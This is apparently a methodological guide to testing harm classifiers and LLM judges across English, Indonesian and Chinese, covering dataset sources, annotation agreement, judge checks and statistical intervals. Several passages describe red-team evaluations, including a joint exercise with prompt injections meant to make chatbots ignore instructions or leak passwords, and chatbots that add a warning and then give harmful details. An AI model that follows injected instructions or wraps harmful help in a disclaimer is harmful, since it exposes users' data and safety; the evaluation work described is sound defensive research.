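Fomin tested detectors of prompt attacks, and SEALGuard may have learned more about harm than those detectors did. Nobody can test this with SEALSBench alone, because its safe prompts all come from Alpaca and holding them out would leave none for training. The test would need safe prompts from another source, preferably ones that mention drugs, weapons or suicide for innocent reasons. Until someone runs it, the 98% is mainly evidence that SEALGuard can distinguish translated Alpaca prompts from translated unsafe ones.

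The existing classifiers' results don't depend on this shortcut in the same way, because the drop in recall is measured between unsafe English prompts and translations of the same prompts. The drop does depend on the quality of the translations. Shan and Yang name translation accuracy as a threat to their results, and they respond by using the same service throughout and publishing the process. That makes the errors consistent and lets others look for them, but it doesn't remove them. If native speakers had checked a few hundred translations, their corrections would have shown how much of the drop could be due to bad Indonesian.

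### IndoSafety and a Chinese counterpart

IndoSafety is the most thorough attempt so far to write safety prompts for Indonesia. It covers formal and colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. One of its prompts asks how to eat broken glass without pain, as dancers do in the Javanese trance dance Kuda Lumping.

Much of the text in *IndoSafety* began in English. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) first translated two English collections of risky prompts with Google's translation service and rated a sample of 100. In one collection only 72% of the sampled prompts were culturally relevant, and in the other only 75% were fluent. A native speaker then corrected the Indonesian and replaced foreign details, changing "DeShawn" to "Slamet" and "Africans" to "Papuans".

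Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 prompts by hand about harms specific to Indonesia. They then had a language model expand these to 1,042 and checked each result. They had considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 for the expansion, but both models' safety filters blocked it. The edited translations brought the total to 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian.

They sampled 500 of these for the comparison between varieties. About a quarter of the 500 concern harms specific to Indonesia. GPT-4o wrote the colloquial versions, Google Translate produced the regional ones, and native speakers reviewed and edited them all. The colloquial prompts are much closer to real messages than formal text is, but they aren't a sample of real messages.

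Azmi and colleagues gave the prompts to ten chatbots and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Six of the chatbots answered in at least one regional language. The table gives the percentage of their replies that GPT-4o labelled unsafe.

| Chatbot | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
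| SeaLLMs | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SEA-LION | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |

Mustafa and Wu report that unsafe replies were substantially more common outside formal Indonesian. This fits the regional-language results for SEA-LION and SahabatAI well, but the differences were smaller for colloquial Indonesian. Eight of the ten chatbots did worse in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, though only SahabatAI did worse by more than about 3 points, and Sailor2 did clearly better.

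Because the prompts are parallel, comparing them pair by pair can help show which differences to take seriously. SahabatAI gave an unsafe reply to 50 prompts only in their colloquial version and to 19 only in their formal version, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-4o, the counts were 15 and 11, which could easily happen by chance.

An evaluator can't reuse IndoSafety's prompts for a risk classifier without more work. The dataset has no harmless prompts written to test for false alarms. In some categories, the harm also lies in the reply rather than the prompt. Asking whether an amulet protects against ghosts isn't harmful, but a chatbot that confirms it as scientific fact gives an unsafe answer by IndoSafety's rules. A classifier that reads only the prompt should let the question through, so the evaluator would have to relabel the prompts first.

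A Chinese dataset built from one of the same English collections, Do-Not-Answer, does include harmless questions. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describe it in *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2025). Three native speakers translated and rephrased the questions, and a fourth reviewed them. The team changed "Christina" to "Zhang San" and added politically sensitive topics, disputed historical events and other regional subjects. They also wrote two variants of the questions, one with the risk better hidden and one that was harmless but kept an alarming word, as in "fat bomb". The full set has 3,042 questions, 999 of them harmless.

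The local questions changed the ranking of the chatbots. Llama-2, the safest model in an earlier English test with Do-Not-Answer, gave the most harmful replies of five models in Chinese, 128 compared with 46 for Qwen. Without the region-specific questions, Llama-2's count was 15. The English test used a smaller Llama-2, so the two tests are only loosely comparable. Part of the change reflects what the dataset counts as harm. The region-specific questions follow national AI regulation, and a frank answer about a disputed event can break a Chinese rule without breaking the rules of a company elsewhere. An evaluator should decide whether such rules apply to the product before including these questions, and report their results separately. The Aya red-teaming dataset, which *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes, labels each harmful prompt as global or local, which makes separate reporting easy.

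### Different harms and different sources

A different mix of harms in each language can create a gap in recall even if the classifier detects each type equally well in both. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of threats and 60% of scams in both English and Indonesian. If 80% of the harmful English texts are threats and the rest are scams, recall in English will be 84%. If the harmful Indonesian texts are half threats and half scams, recall there will be 75%. The 9-point gap disappears if the evaluator collects the same proportions in each language, or averages the recall for each category using the same weights in both.

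The source of the texts matters just as much. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 Chinese texts. The 5,000 harmful ones come from the violation records of a large social platform. They are native texts and include the sound-alike words that users substitute to escape filters. The 1,000 harmless texts come from a Chinese version of Alpaca. The set therefore has the same flaw as SEALSBench, because a classifier can separate slangy posts from tidy chatbot answers without judging harm. It also can't be used to measure how often a classifier would flag harmless posts from the platform, because it contains none.

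*VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by collecting both harmful and harmless texts from the same four Chinese platforms. Of its 8,000 posts and comments, 1,440 are difficult harmless ones, such as posts that quote abuse to object to it. GPT-5.5 still reached an average F1 of 97.6% over the harmful and harmless classes without fine-tuning. A high score on a set like this is more credible because a model can't achieve it just by recognising the source or spotting an offensive word. In BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues instead created safe prompts by changing unsafe ones as little as possible.

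A sampling rule that looks neutral can affect languages differently. Yuan and colleagues kept only texts of at least 15 characters, which is sensible for a Chinese-only set. In a bilingual set, the same rule would keep the Indonesian threat *Aku akan membunuhmu* ("I'm going to kill you", 19 characters) and drop its Chinese equivalent, 我要杀了你 (5 characters).

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of news reports about AI-related harm, drawn mainly from English and Chinese sources, with no specifically Indonesian one. It shows how easily an evaluator could mistake a difference between sources for a difference between languages. The articles are about harm rather than harmful themselves, but collecting harmful texts raises the same sampling problem. After finding the articles about AI risks, Zhang and colleagues separated reports of concrete incidents from general discussion.

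| Source | Articles about AI risks | Concrete incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, open web crawl | 390,000 | 80,200 | 21% |
| Chinese, open archive | 7,900 | 1,400 | 18% |
| Chinese, licensed collection of negative news | 369,000 | 177,000 | 48% |

The share of articles reporting concrete incidents is more than twice as high in the two Chinese rows combined as in English. This is probably because nearly all the Chinese articles come from a commercial collection already limited to negative news. The open archive gives no support for a similar difference between Chinese and English media. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the source composition alongside any comparison between languages.

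### Texts that a classifier has already chosen

Posts that a platform has removed are the easiest harmful posts to find. If a filter made most of the removals, the sample excludes the harmful posts it missed, so a new classifier that resembles the filter will look far better than it is.

The choice of test texts can distort a comparison between languages more than it distorts either language's result. In an invented example, each of two languages has 1,000 threats, and the old filter missed more of them in Indonesian. In both languages, the new classifier catches 95% of the threats the old filter flagged and 40% of those it missed.

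| | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the old filter flagged | 700 | 400 |
| Of these, caught by the new classifier | 665 | 380 |
| Threats the old filter missed | 300 | 600 |
| Of these, caught by the new classifier | 120 | 240 |
| Recall on all threats | 78.5% | 62% |
| Recall on flagged threats only | 95% | 95% |

On a test set of removed posts, the classifier would score 95% in both languages, which would hide a gap of 16.5 points. ChineseHarm-Bench could hide a gap in the same way because all its harmful texts come from violation records, which leave out harmful posts that the platform's filters, staff and users all missed.

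Quality checks can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Zhao and colleagues had five language models label each BabelSafe text and kept only those on which at least four agreed. This removes doubtful labels, but also many of the borderline texts on which a classifier is most likely to fail. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English texts, machine-translated them and translated them back into English, keeping a text only if a guard model gave the original and the back-translation the same safety label. This catches translations that have lost the harmful content. It probably also drops texts close to that guard model's threshold, so the remaining set would be a poor test of that model or related models.

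RiskNet's language model found 97% of the relevant reports in a sample of 2,000 articles, all about AI. In a separate test, the keyword filter that first selects such articles let through 96% of known incident reports. If both rates held for the same articles, the whole process would find about 93% of relevant reports.

### Versions of one text in training and test

A classifier trained on an English prompt may recognise its Indonesian translation in the test without having learned anything general. Shan and Yang guarded against this by keeping all ten versions of each prompt together in either the training set or the test set. Although they trained on only 5% of the data, a random split would have left about 37% of the test prompts with at least one other version in the training set.

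Reports about the same incident can be near-copies, just as translations can. RiskNet groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, and only 6% of the reports are the only one about their incident. If a random 80% of the reports went into the training set, at least three quarters of the test reports would be about an incident that also appears in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all reports about an incident together, in either the training set or the test set. For user posts, the equivalent group might be a conversation thread, or the copies of a scam message that thousands of accounts send with a different phone number each time.

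Software that compares spelling finds only some of these copies. Yuan and colleagues removed texts whose similarity score was 95% or higher, which catches a copy with a changed phone number but not a paraphrase or a translation. IndoSafety's training data may contain paraphrases of its test prompts. Both sets come from the same pool of 2,514 prompts, so prompts that the language model based on the same handwritten examples can end up in both.

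An evaluator who tests another company's classifier usually doesn't know what is in its training data. Public English collections such as BeaverTails are obvious choices for training a guard model. If the classifier was trained on the English originals but not the translations, its measured English recall will be too high and the gap between languages will look larger than it is. New, unpublished texts are the safest protection against this.

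### An order of work for the three sets

The English, Indonesian and Chinese sets should each have a native part and a parallel part. It's best to collect the native texts first, because they can then be translated to make the parallel part.

1. List the harms that the classifier's policy covers, and mark each one as shared by all three languages or specific to a place. Fix the proportions of the shared harms now, so that they don't depend on what turns out to be easy to find.

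2. Collect native texts in each language from the same kind of place and the same period. Take a random sample of all messages, then add keyword searches and user reports to get enough harmful ones. Record how each text was found, since only the random sample reflects what the classifier will meet in use. Don't discard texts because an existing filter missed them.

3. Take the harmless texts from the same places. Include some that quote abuse, report a crime or use violent words in jokes.

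4. Choose originals for the parallel part from all three native sets, ideally a third from each. If every original is English, then only the Indonesian and Chinese texts will read like translations.

5. Machine-translate the originals and have native speakers edit them, with instructions to keep the tone as well as the meaning. An angry post full of slang should not come back as formal Indonesian. For Chinese, decide which users need simplified characters and which need traditional ones. Where an editor replaces a local detail, keep a note of the change.

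6. Put translations, paraphrases, copied messages and posts from one thread into groups, and give each group a number. Set some groups aside for choosing the threshold and leave the rest untouched until the final test.

7. Check for shortcuts before paying for labels on the full set. Label a small sample in each language and try to predict harm from text length, punctuation and source alone. If that works much better than chance, go back and collect harmless texts that look more like the harmful ones.

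8. Write a table of what each set contains, by source, date, type of harm, original language and language variety. Publish it with the results, even if the texts themselves have to stay private.

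## Labelling risk the same way in three languages

After collecting the texts, an evaluator needs annotators to decide which ones are harmful. If annotators label one language more strictly or more carelessly than the others, that alone can create a gap between languages, as 20 wrong Indonesian labels did in the earlier example.

### One policy with local examples

A labelling policy defines what counts as harmful. Its rules should be the same in all three languages, but native speakers should write the examples for their own language rather than translate them. The rule "A threat states or implies that the writer will hurt someone" works in any language, but an Indonesian annotator can't tell from it, or from any English example, whether *awas kamu* (roughly "you watch out") is a threat. Most of the examples should be borderline, and each should include a reason for its label.

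Breaking a rule into yes/no questions makes it easier to apply. For IndoSafety, Azmi and colleagues wrote such questions in Indonesian, and GPT-4o used them to label the chatbots' replies. On religious insults, they asked whether the reply insults a religion and whether it could offend believers if published. A single "yes" was enough for the reply to be labelled harmful. The second question is broad, since even a fair account of a religious dispute could offend somebody.

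Each harm should also have the same number of questions in every language. If annotators wrongly answer "yes" to each question 5% of the time, independently, they will mark 10% of safe texts as harmful with two questions and 14% with three.

### Training annotators and measuring agreement

Each language needs at least two native speakers who label independently and a third who settles disagreements. A reasonable way to train them is to have everyone label the same 50 texts, discuss the differences, clarify the policy and repeat with 50 new texts. The final test set shouldn't include any of these texts.

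Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts to which both give the same label, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each marks half the texts as harmful, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.80. If each marks only 10 as harmful, $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44. An evaluator who compares kappa between languages should therefore use sets with a similar share of harmful texts.

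The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which texts are harmful. In the second case, 15 texts were marked harmful by at least one annotator, but only five by both. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) has a real example from Indonesian, though its annotators judged translated conversations rather than harm. They agreed 70.0% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.093. The paper attributes the low kappa to lopsided labels, since about four in five items were judged satisfactory. But the same figures imply that when one annotator called a conversation unsatisfactory, another agreed only about 28% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. If annotators agreed that poorly on which texts are harmful, a classifier's measured recall would mean very little.

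Annotators also tend to agree less when labels are finer. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people labelling Bengali responses had a kappa of 0.586 with two labels and 0.286 with four.

Good agreement within each team doesn't show that the teams apply the same standard. All the Indonesian annotators might count insults as threats and agree perfectly with each other. To check for this, both teams should label the parallel texts in their own language. If the English team marks 40% as harmful and the Indonesian team 55%, bilingual reviewers can read the texts whose labels differ and decide whether the difference comes from the translation or the standard.

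### How labelling errors create a gap

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both English and Indonesian, and each test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe texts. The English labels are all correct. In Indonesian, annotators mislabel 10% of each class, and their errors are independent of the classifier's.

| Indonesian label | Truly harmful texts | Truly safe texts | Flagged by the classifier | Measured rate |
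|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 810 + 5 = 815 | Recall 0.815 |
| Safe | 100 | 900 | 90 + 45 = 135 | False positive rate 0.135 |

The classifier is equally good in both languages, but its recall looks 8.5 points lower in Indonesian and its false positive rate almost three times as high. With $R$ for true recall, $F$ for the true false positive rate and $e$ for the share of each class that annotators mislabel, the general result for balanced sets is

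$$\text{measured recall} = (1-e)R + eF$$

$$\text{measured false positive rate} = (1-e)F + eR$$

Label errors reduce measured recall far more when harmful texts are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, the same 10% error rate leaves 90 harmful texts correctly labelled and 90 safe texts mislabelled as harmful. Half the texts labelled harmful are then safe, and measured recall drops to 0.475.

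If the annotators' errors are not independent of the classifier's, the measured figures depend on which texts are mislabelled. In the balanced example, the annotators might mislabel the 100 harmful texts that the classifier misses, and their 100 mislabelled safe texts might include all 50 that it wrongly flags. Measured recall would then be 0.95 and the false positive rate zero, so the classifier would look better in Indonesian than in English. If the annotators mislabelled only texts that the classifier gets right, recall would be 0.80 and the false positive rate 0.15. Errors shared by the annotators and the classifier are probably the more common problem. They are likely when the classifier learned from the same annotators' labels, or when both treat swearing as a sign of harm, and they can hide a real gap between languages.

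Two annotators who each make 10% independent errors on a balanced set will agree on 82% of the texts, for a kappa of 0.64. Researchers often call that "substantial" agreement, but an evaluator who uses one annotator's labels could still find a false gap in recall of 8.5 points. A majority vote of three such annotators would cut the error rate to 2.8% and the false gap to 2.4 points. The vote wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

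Label quality seems to differ between English and Chinese. For *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labelled the safety of 100 chatbot responses in each language. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.86 in English and 0.76 in Chinese. If the classes were balanced and the labellers' errors independent, each labeller would be wrong about 4% of the time in English and 6% in Chinese. This difference alone would make the classifier in the example look about two points worse in Chinese.

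### The joint testing led by Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a large test of how well an LLM judge, a language model that labels in place of a person, agrees with people in different languages. Government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The institute published the results in June 2025, and a later version is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The results are useful here as evidence about labelling, but they don't show how well any risk classifier detects harm, because the participants tested chatbots' responses rather than classifiers.

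The participants started from 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its instructions or reveal a password, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They produced over 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. For some languages, they translated only part of the set. Indonesian was not included, and its closest relative in the set is Malay.

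In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third, unnamed model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, considering safety first and relevance second. Each participant's annotators then labelled responses in the languages they knew. Where they disagreed with the judge model, they recorded why, and their label overrode its label. By the human labels, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable on average, with slightly lower rates in other languages than in English.

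The judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English and Malay. The most common disagreement occurred when the chatbot opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The chatbot explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this response acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

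In Mandarin, annotators and the judge disagreed on about one label in ten. Some of these cases were borderline. For example, when a chatbot leaked only the first letter of a user's name, the annotator counted the attack as successful and the judge did not. Annotators also disagreed with each other. When a response accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the Chinese annotator called the attack successful and the English annotator called it unsuccessful. One more sentence in the policy would have settled this disagreement, which had nothing to do with the language.

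Both chatbots did worse in Mandarin than in English. Only 65% of one chatbot's responses to the Mandarin prompt injections were acceptable, and 67% of the other's. Three kinds of attack succeeded more than half the time. The Mandarin chapter, written by the Australian team, attributes many of the differences from English to the chatbots giving different answers rather than to the labelling. Across all languages, the participants attributed over 80% of such differences to this.

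The disagreement rates don't reliably rank how well the judge handles each language. Cantonese had a low rate, but its prompts included no prompt injections, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the participants used them. The annotators also seem to have interpreted the guidelines differently. The Cantonese annotator accepted detailed help with a fake video of a public figure because it came with a warning, though they noted that this rule was questionable. Annotators for other languages rejected similar responses. In French, the judge and the annotators disagreed on only 3% of acceptability labels, compared with 8.3% overall, so the overall rates probably also reflect disagreements about what counts as a refusal.

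Translation caused further labelling problems. A request to "forge" handwriting became *menyalin* in Malay, which means "copy", as it does in Indonesian, and sounds much more innocent. Any test set that reuses labels across translations can therefore contain wrong labels. For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues labelled 1,341 Singlish texts and gave the same labels to the Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations. Language experts rated a sample of the translations, which reduces the risk, but native speakers could check the labels directly by labelling some of the translations without seeing the originals' labels.

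### Disagreements about law and culture

Some disagreements remain even when everyone understands the policy. In the joint testing, a Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer counted as harmful. For example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so providing the full text there is legal.

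The policy should state which country's law applies, or that none does. If local law matters, annotators can give each text two labels, one under the company's common policy and one under the law where the company operates. An Indonesian post supporting independence for Papua might be acceptable under the common policy but not under local law. A comparison between languages should use only the common label, because local rules can differ greatly in scope. For example, Zhao and colleagues extracted 157 safety rules from AI regulations for their Chinese test set and 20 for their Korean one.

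When annotators disagree about how offensive a text is, the evaluator should keep every vote and report results with and without the contested texts. Another option is an intermediate label, like "sensitive" in SEA-SafeguardBench, a test set for Southeast Asia. The Korean team in the joint testing also recommended a scale with more than two levels, after four reviewers often disagreed and some changed their minds on a second reading. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds after seeing the judge's output, which is a good reason to hide it until they finish labelling.

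### LLM judges in Indonesian and Chinese

There is little direct evidence on how well LLM judges label harm in Indonesian. Azmi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 100 formal and 100 colloquial Indonesian prompts and found high agreement. They report no such check for Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau, so GPT-4o's judging errors could partly explain the higher rates of unsafe replies found for several chatbots in those languages.

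Outside safety, the Indonesian evidence is less encouraging. In the study of translated conversations, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human annotators on 69.6% of 995 Indonesian verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, which was little more than would be expected by chance.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had one native speaker per language choose the better of two responses for about 100 pairs. Agreement between the speaker and the judge (kappa) was 0.646 in Chinese and 0.657 in English, which suggests that a judge can compare responses about equally well in both languages. Deciding whether a single response is harmful is a different task, and the joint testing found more disagreement on safety labels in Mandarin than in English.

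Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used two language models as judges to label refusals in English and five Indian languages, and the judges agreed with a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language. Native speakers then reviewed the first judge's labels. Their kappa with that judge was 0.56 in Telugu and at least 0.85 in the other four languages they reviewed. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the problem may have been those prompts more than the language. The reviewers could see the judge's labels, which probably raised agreement in every language.

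Researchers often skip such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team used a judge for dialogues in five languages, including Chinese, but checked it against people only in English. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Indonesian, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them.

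### How to check a judge

The following procedure gives a judge the separate check in each language that the Frontier Model Forum calls for.

1. Run the judge on the texts or responses it will label in the evaluation, with the same policy the annotators use. Choose its instructions, including whether they are in English or the local language, on a separate set. Avoid a judge from the same model family as the classifier, because the two may make the same errors.

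2. In each language, draw a random sample from the items the judge called harmful and another from those it called safe. Cover every type of harm. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, researchers checked 5% of the responses, balanced across harms, languages and models.

3. Have two native speakers label the sample without seeing the judge's labels or each other's, and a third settle the differences. The choice of person matters. In the Bengali test, the judge's kappa was 0.666 with one annotator and 0.557 with the other, on either side of the 0.65 that the researchers had set as the minimum.

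4. Calculate the judge's recall and false positive rate, and scale the samples back up first. Suppose the judge calls 200 of 1,000 texts harmful and 800 safe, and people check 100 of each. They find that 90 of the first hundred and 5 of the second are harmful. The full set then has about 180 harmful texts that the judge caught and 40 that it missed, so its recall is 82%. Using the raw sample would give 90/95, or 95%. Its false positive rate is 20/780, or 2.6%. Report both with confidence intervals.

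5. Compare the judge's agreement with people to their agreement with each other. Then read the disagreements and group them by prompt, since a few bad prompts can make a judge look weak in a whole language.

6. Work out how large a gap the judge's errors could create. If the judge in step 4 labelled a balanced set for the classifier in the earlier example, with independent errors, measured recall would be 0.87 instead of 0.90. The false positive rate would be 0.18 instead of 0.05, because the classifier would correctly flag many harmful texts that the judge had called safe. If errors of that size could change the conclusion, have people label the whole test set.

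7. Repeat the check when the judge model, its instructions, the policy or the source of the texts changes.

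## How many texts each language needs

Even perfectly labelled texts are only a sample of what people write, so a different batch of 60 harmful Indonesian texts would give a somewhat different recall by chance. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful English texts, 261 of 300 Chinese and 48 of 60 Indonesian. Its recall is 90%, 87% and 80%, which looks like a steady decline from the best-resourced language to the least-resourced. Most of the uncertainty about that decline comes from the small Indonesian sample.

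### The uncertainty in one recall figure

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value 95% of the time. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the sample's result. The standard error is the typical distance between that result and the truth, and for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ texts it is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language model tests with many questions. For Indonesian, the interval is 80% plus or minus 10.1 points, or 69.9% to 90.1%.

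The weakness of this formula is that it calculates the spread as if the true recall were exactly the observed 80%. The Wilson interval instead goes through the possible true values and uses the spread that each one would produce. If the true recall were 68.2%, the standard error for 60 texts would be 6.0 points, and a result of 80% would be 1.96 standard errors too high. If it were 88.2%, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and 80% would be 1.96 standard errors too low. The interval contains everything in between. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

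$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Language | Harmful texts caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Chinese | 261 of 300 | 87% | 82.7% to 90.3% |
| Indonesian | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68.2% to 88.2% |

For English, the two formulas differ by at most 0.2 points, but the choice between them matters in small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also chose Wilson after simulating tests with fewer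 than 100 items.

If the company's minimum recall is 85%, English passes because its whole interval is above that. Chinese recall is above the minimum, but its interval extends below it, so 261 of 300 doesn't establish a pass. The 270 of 300 threats in the earlier Indonesian example would narrowly establish one, with an interval of 86.1% to 92.9%. Indonesian recall here is below the minimum, but its interval includes 85%, so the 60 texts don't establish a failure either.

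A plus-or-minus range after a score may leave out the uncertainty that comes from sampling the test texts. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Classification approaches Enabling Topic Discovery for Multilingual Social Media Data*, Uniyal, Bashar and Nayak (2026) tested how well classifiers identified tweets about hydrogen energy, using 750 tweets in each of four languages. Equal test sizes are good practice. But in their accuracy for Japanese, 79.85 ± 0.66, the ± 0.66 covers only how much the score varied when they retrained the model. Sampling error from using 750 tweets adds about 2.9 points either way.

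### The uncertainty in a gap

The evidence for a gap between English and Indonesian is fairly good, even though their intervals overlap slightly, between 88.0% and 88.2%. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a gap. When the overlap is this small, two languages could be equal only if both results were off by nearly the maximum their intervals allow, in opposite directions.

Newcombe's method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better option than the textbook formula, computes an interval for the gap from the two Wilson intervals. The English recall is 2.0 points above the bottom of its interval, and the Indonesian recall is 8.2 points below the top of its interval. Combining these distances gives $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 8.2^2} \approx 8.4$, so the gap of 10 points could be as small as 1.6. The same calculation with the distances to the top of the English interval (1.7)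 and the bottom of the Indonesian interval (11.8) gives an upper end of 21.9.

| Comparison | Gap in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| English minus Chinese | 3 points | about −1 to 8 |
| English minus Indonesian | 10 points | about 2 to 22 |
| Chinese minus Indonesian | 7 points | about −2 to 19 |

The Chinese result is compatible with no gap, but the gap could also be 8 points, so the evaluator can't conclude either that recall is lower in Chinese or that the classifier works equally well in Chinese. Any Chinese shortfall is probably smaller than 8 points. Whether a shortfall of that size is tolerable is a decision for whoever runs the platform, ideally made before the test.

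For Indonesian, the evaluator can report that recall is probably lower than in English, but not by how much. A gap of 2 points might not be worth fixing, but a gap of 22 might be a reason not to launch. The evidence for any gap is also borderline, because the textbook formula for a difference gives an interval of −0.3 to 20.3 points, which just includes zero. Since the conclusion depends on which reasonable formula the evaluator chooses, it shouldn't carry much weight until someone collects more texts.

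The evaluator cannot rank Chinese above Indonesian, even though only Indonesian differs detectably from English. This pattern is common when languages have test sets of different sizes.

Each extra comparison raises the chance of finding a false gap. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) recommend following machine translation research, where evaluators require stronger evidence from each test when they run many. The simplest such rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With two comparisons to English, each needs a 97.5% interval, and the lower end of the interval for the Indonesian gap falls from 1.6 points to 0.7. An evaluator who compares two languages with English on 12 types of harm runs 24 comparisons. If there were no real gaps and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one false gap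 at the usual 5% level would be about 71%.

### How an average hides the small language

The classifier's recall over all 1,360 texts is 88.9% (1,209/1,360), with a 95% interval of 87.1% to 90.5%. Indonesian supplies only 4% of the texts, so if recall in Indonesian fell from 80% to 50%, the pooled figure would fall only to 87.6%. Anyone watching only the pooled figure would see a change within ordinary sampling error, while the classifier missed half of all Indonesian threats.

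An unweighted mean gives each language a third of the weight. It starts at 85.7% and falls to 75.7% after the collapse, a drop of 10 points that is easy to notice. But it is less precise than the pooled recall, with a standard error of about 1.9 points instead of 0.9, and 85% of its variance comes from the 60 Indonesian texts. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) also gives languages equal weight regardless of test size, and calculates the error of the mean from the errors of the individual languages. Its standard errors are at most half a point. Errors cancel out much less with three languages, one of which has few texts.

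Even the unweighted mean can't replace the separate results, since recalls of 99%, 98% and 60% would also average 85.7%.

A mean over three languages also describes only those three. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, separated the variation between languages from the variation that comes from resampling the test questions and rerunning the model. For four language models answering questions, the standard deviation of scores was 5 to 12 points between languages and averaged 0.7 to 1.5 points within a language. The choice of languages therefore added far more uncertainty to the overall average than the choice of questions did. Doubling the texts in English, Chinese and Indonesian would do very little to reduce the uncertainty of a claim about languages in general.

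### Planning the numbers before collecting

Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap really exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe 80% as the usual minimum. For two separate sets of equal size, with true recalls $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of harmful texts needed in each language is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

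The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of texts needed, or a little less when the recalls also change, because the gap is squared in the denominator.

| True recalls to tell apart | Harmful texts needed in each language |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 197 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |
| 90% and 87% | 1,772 |

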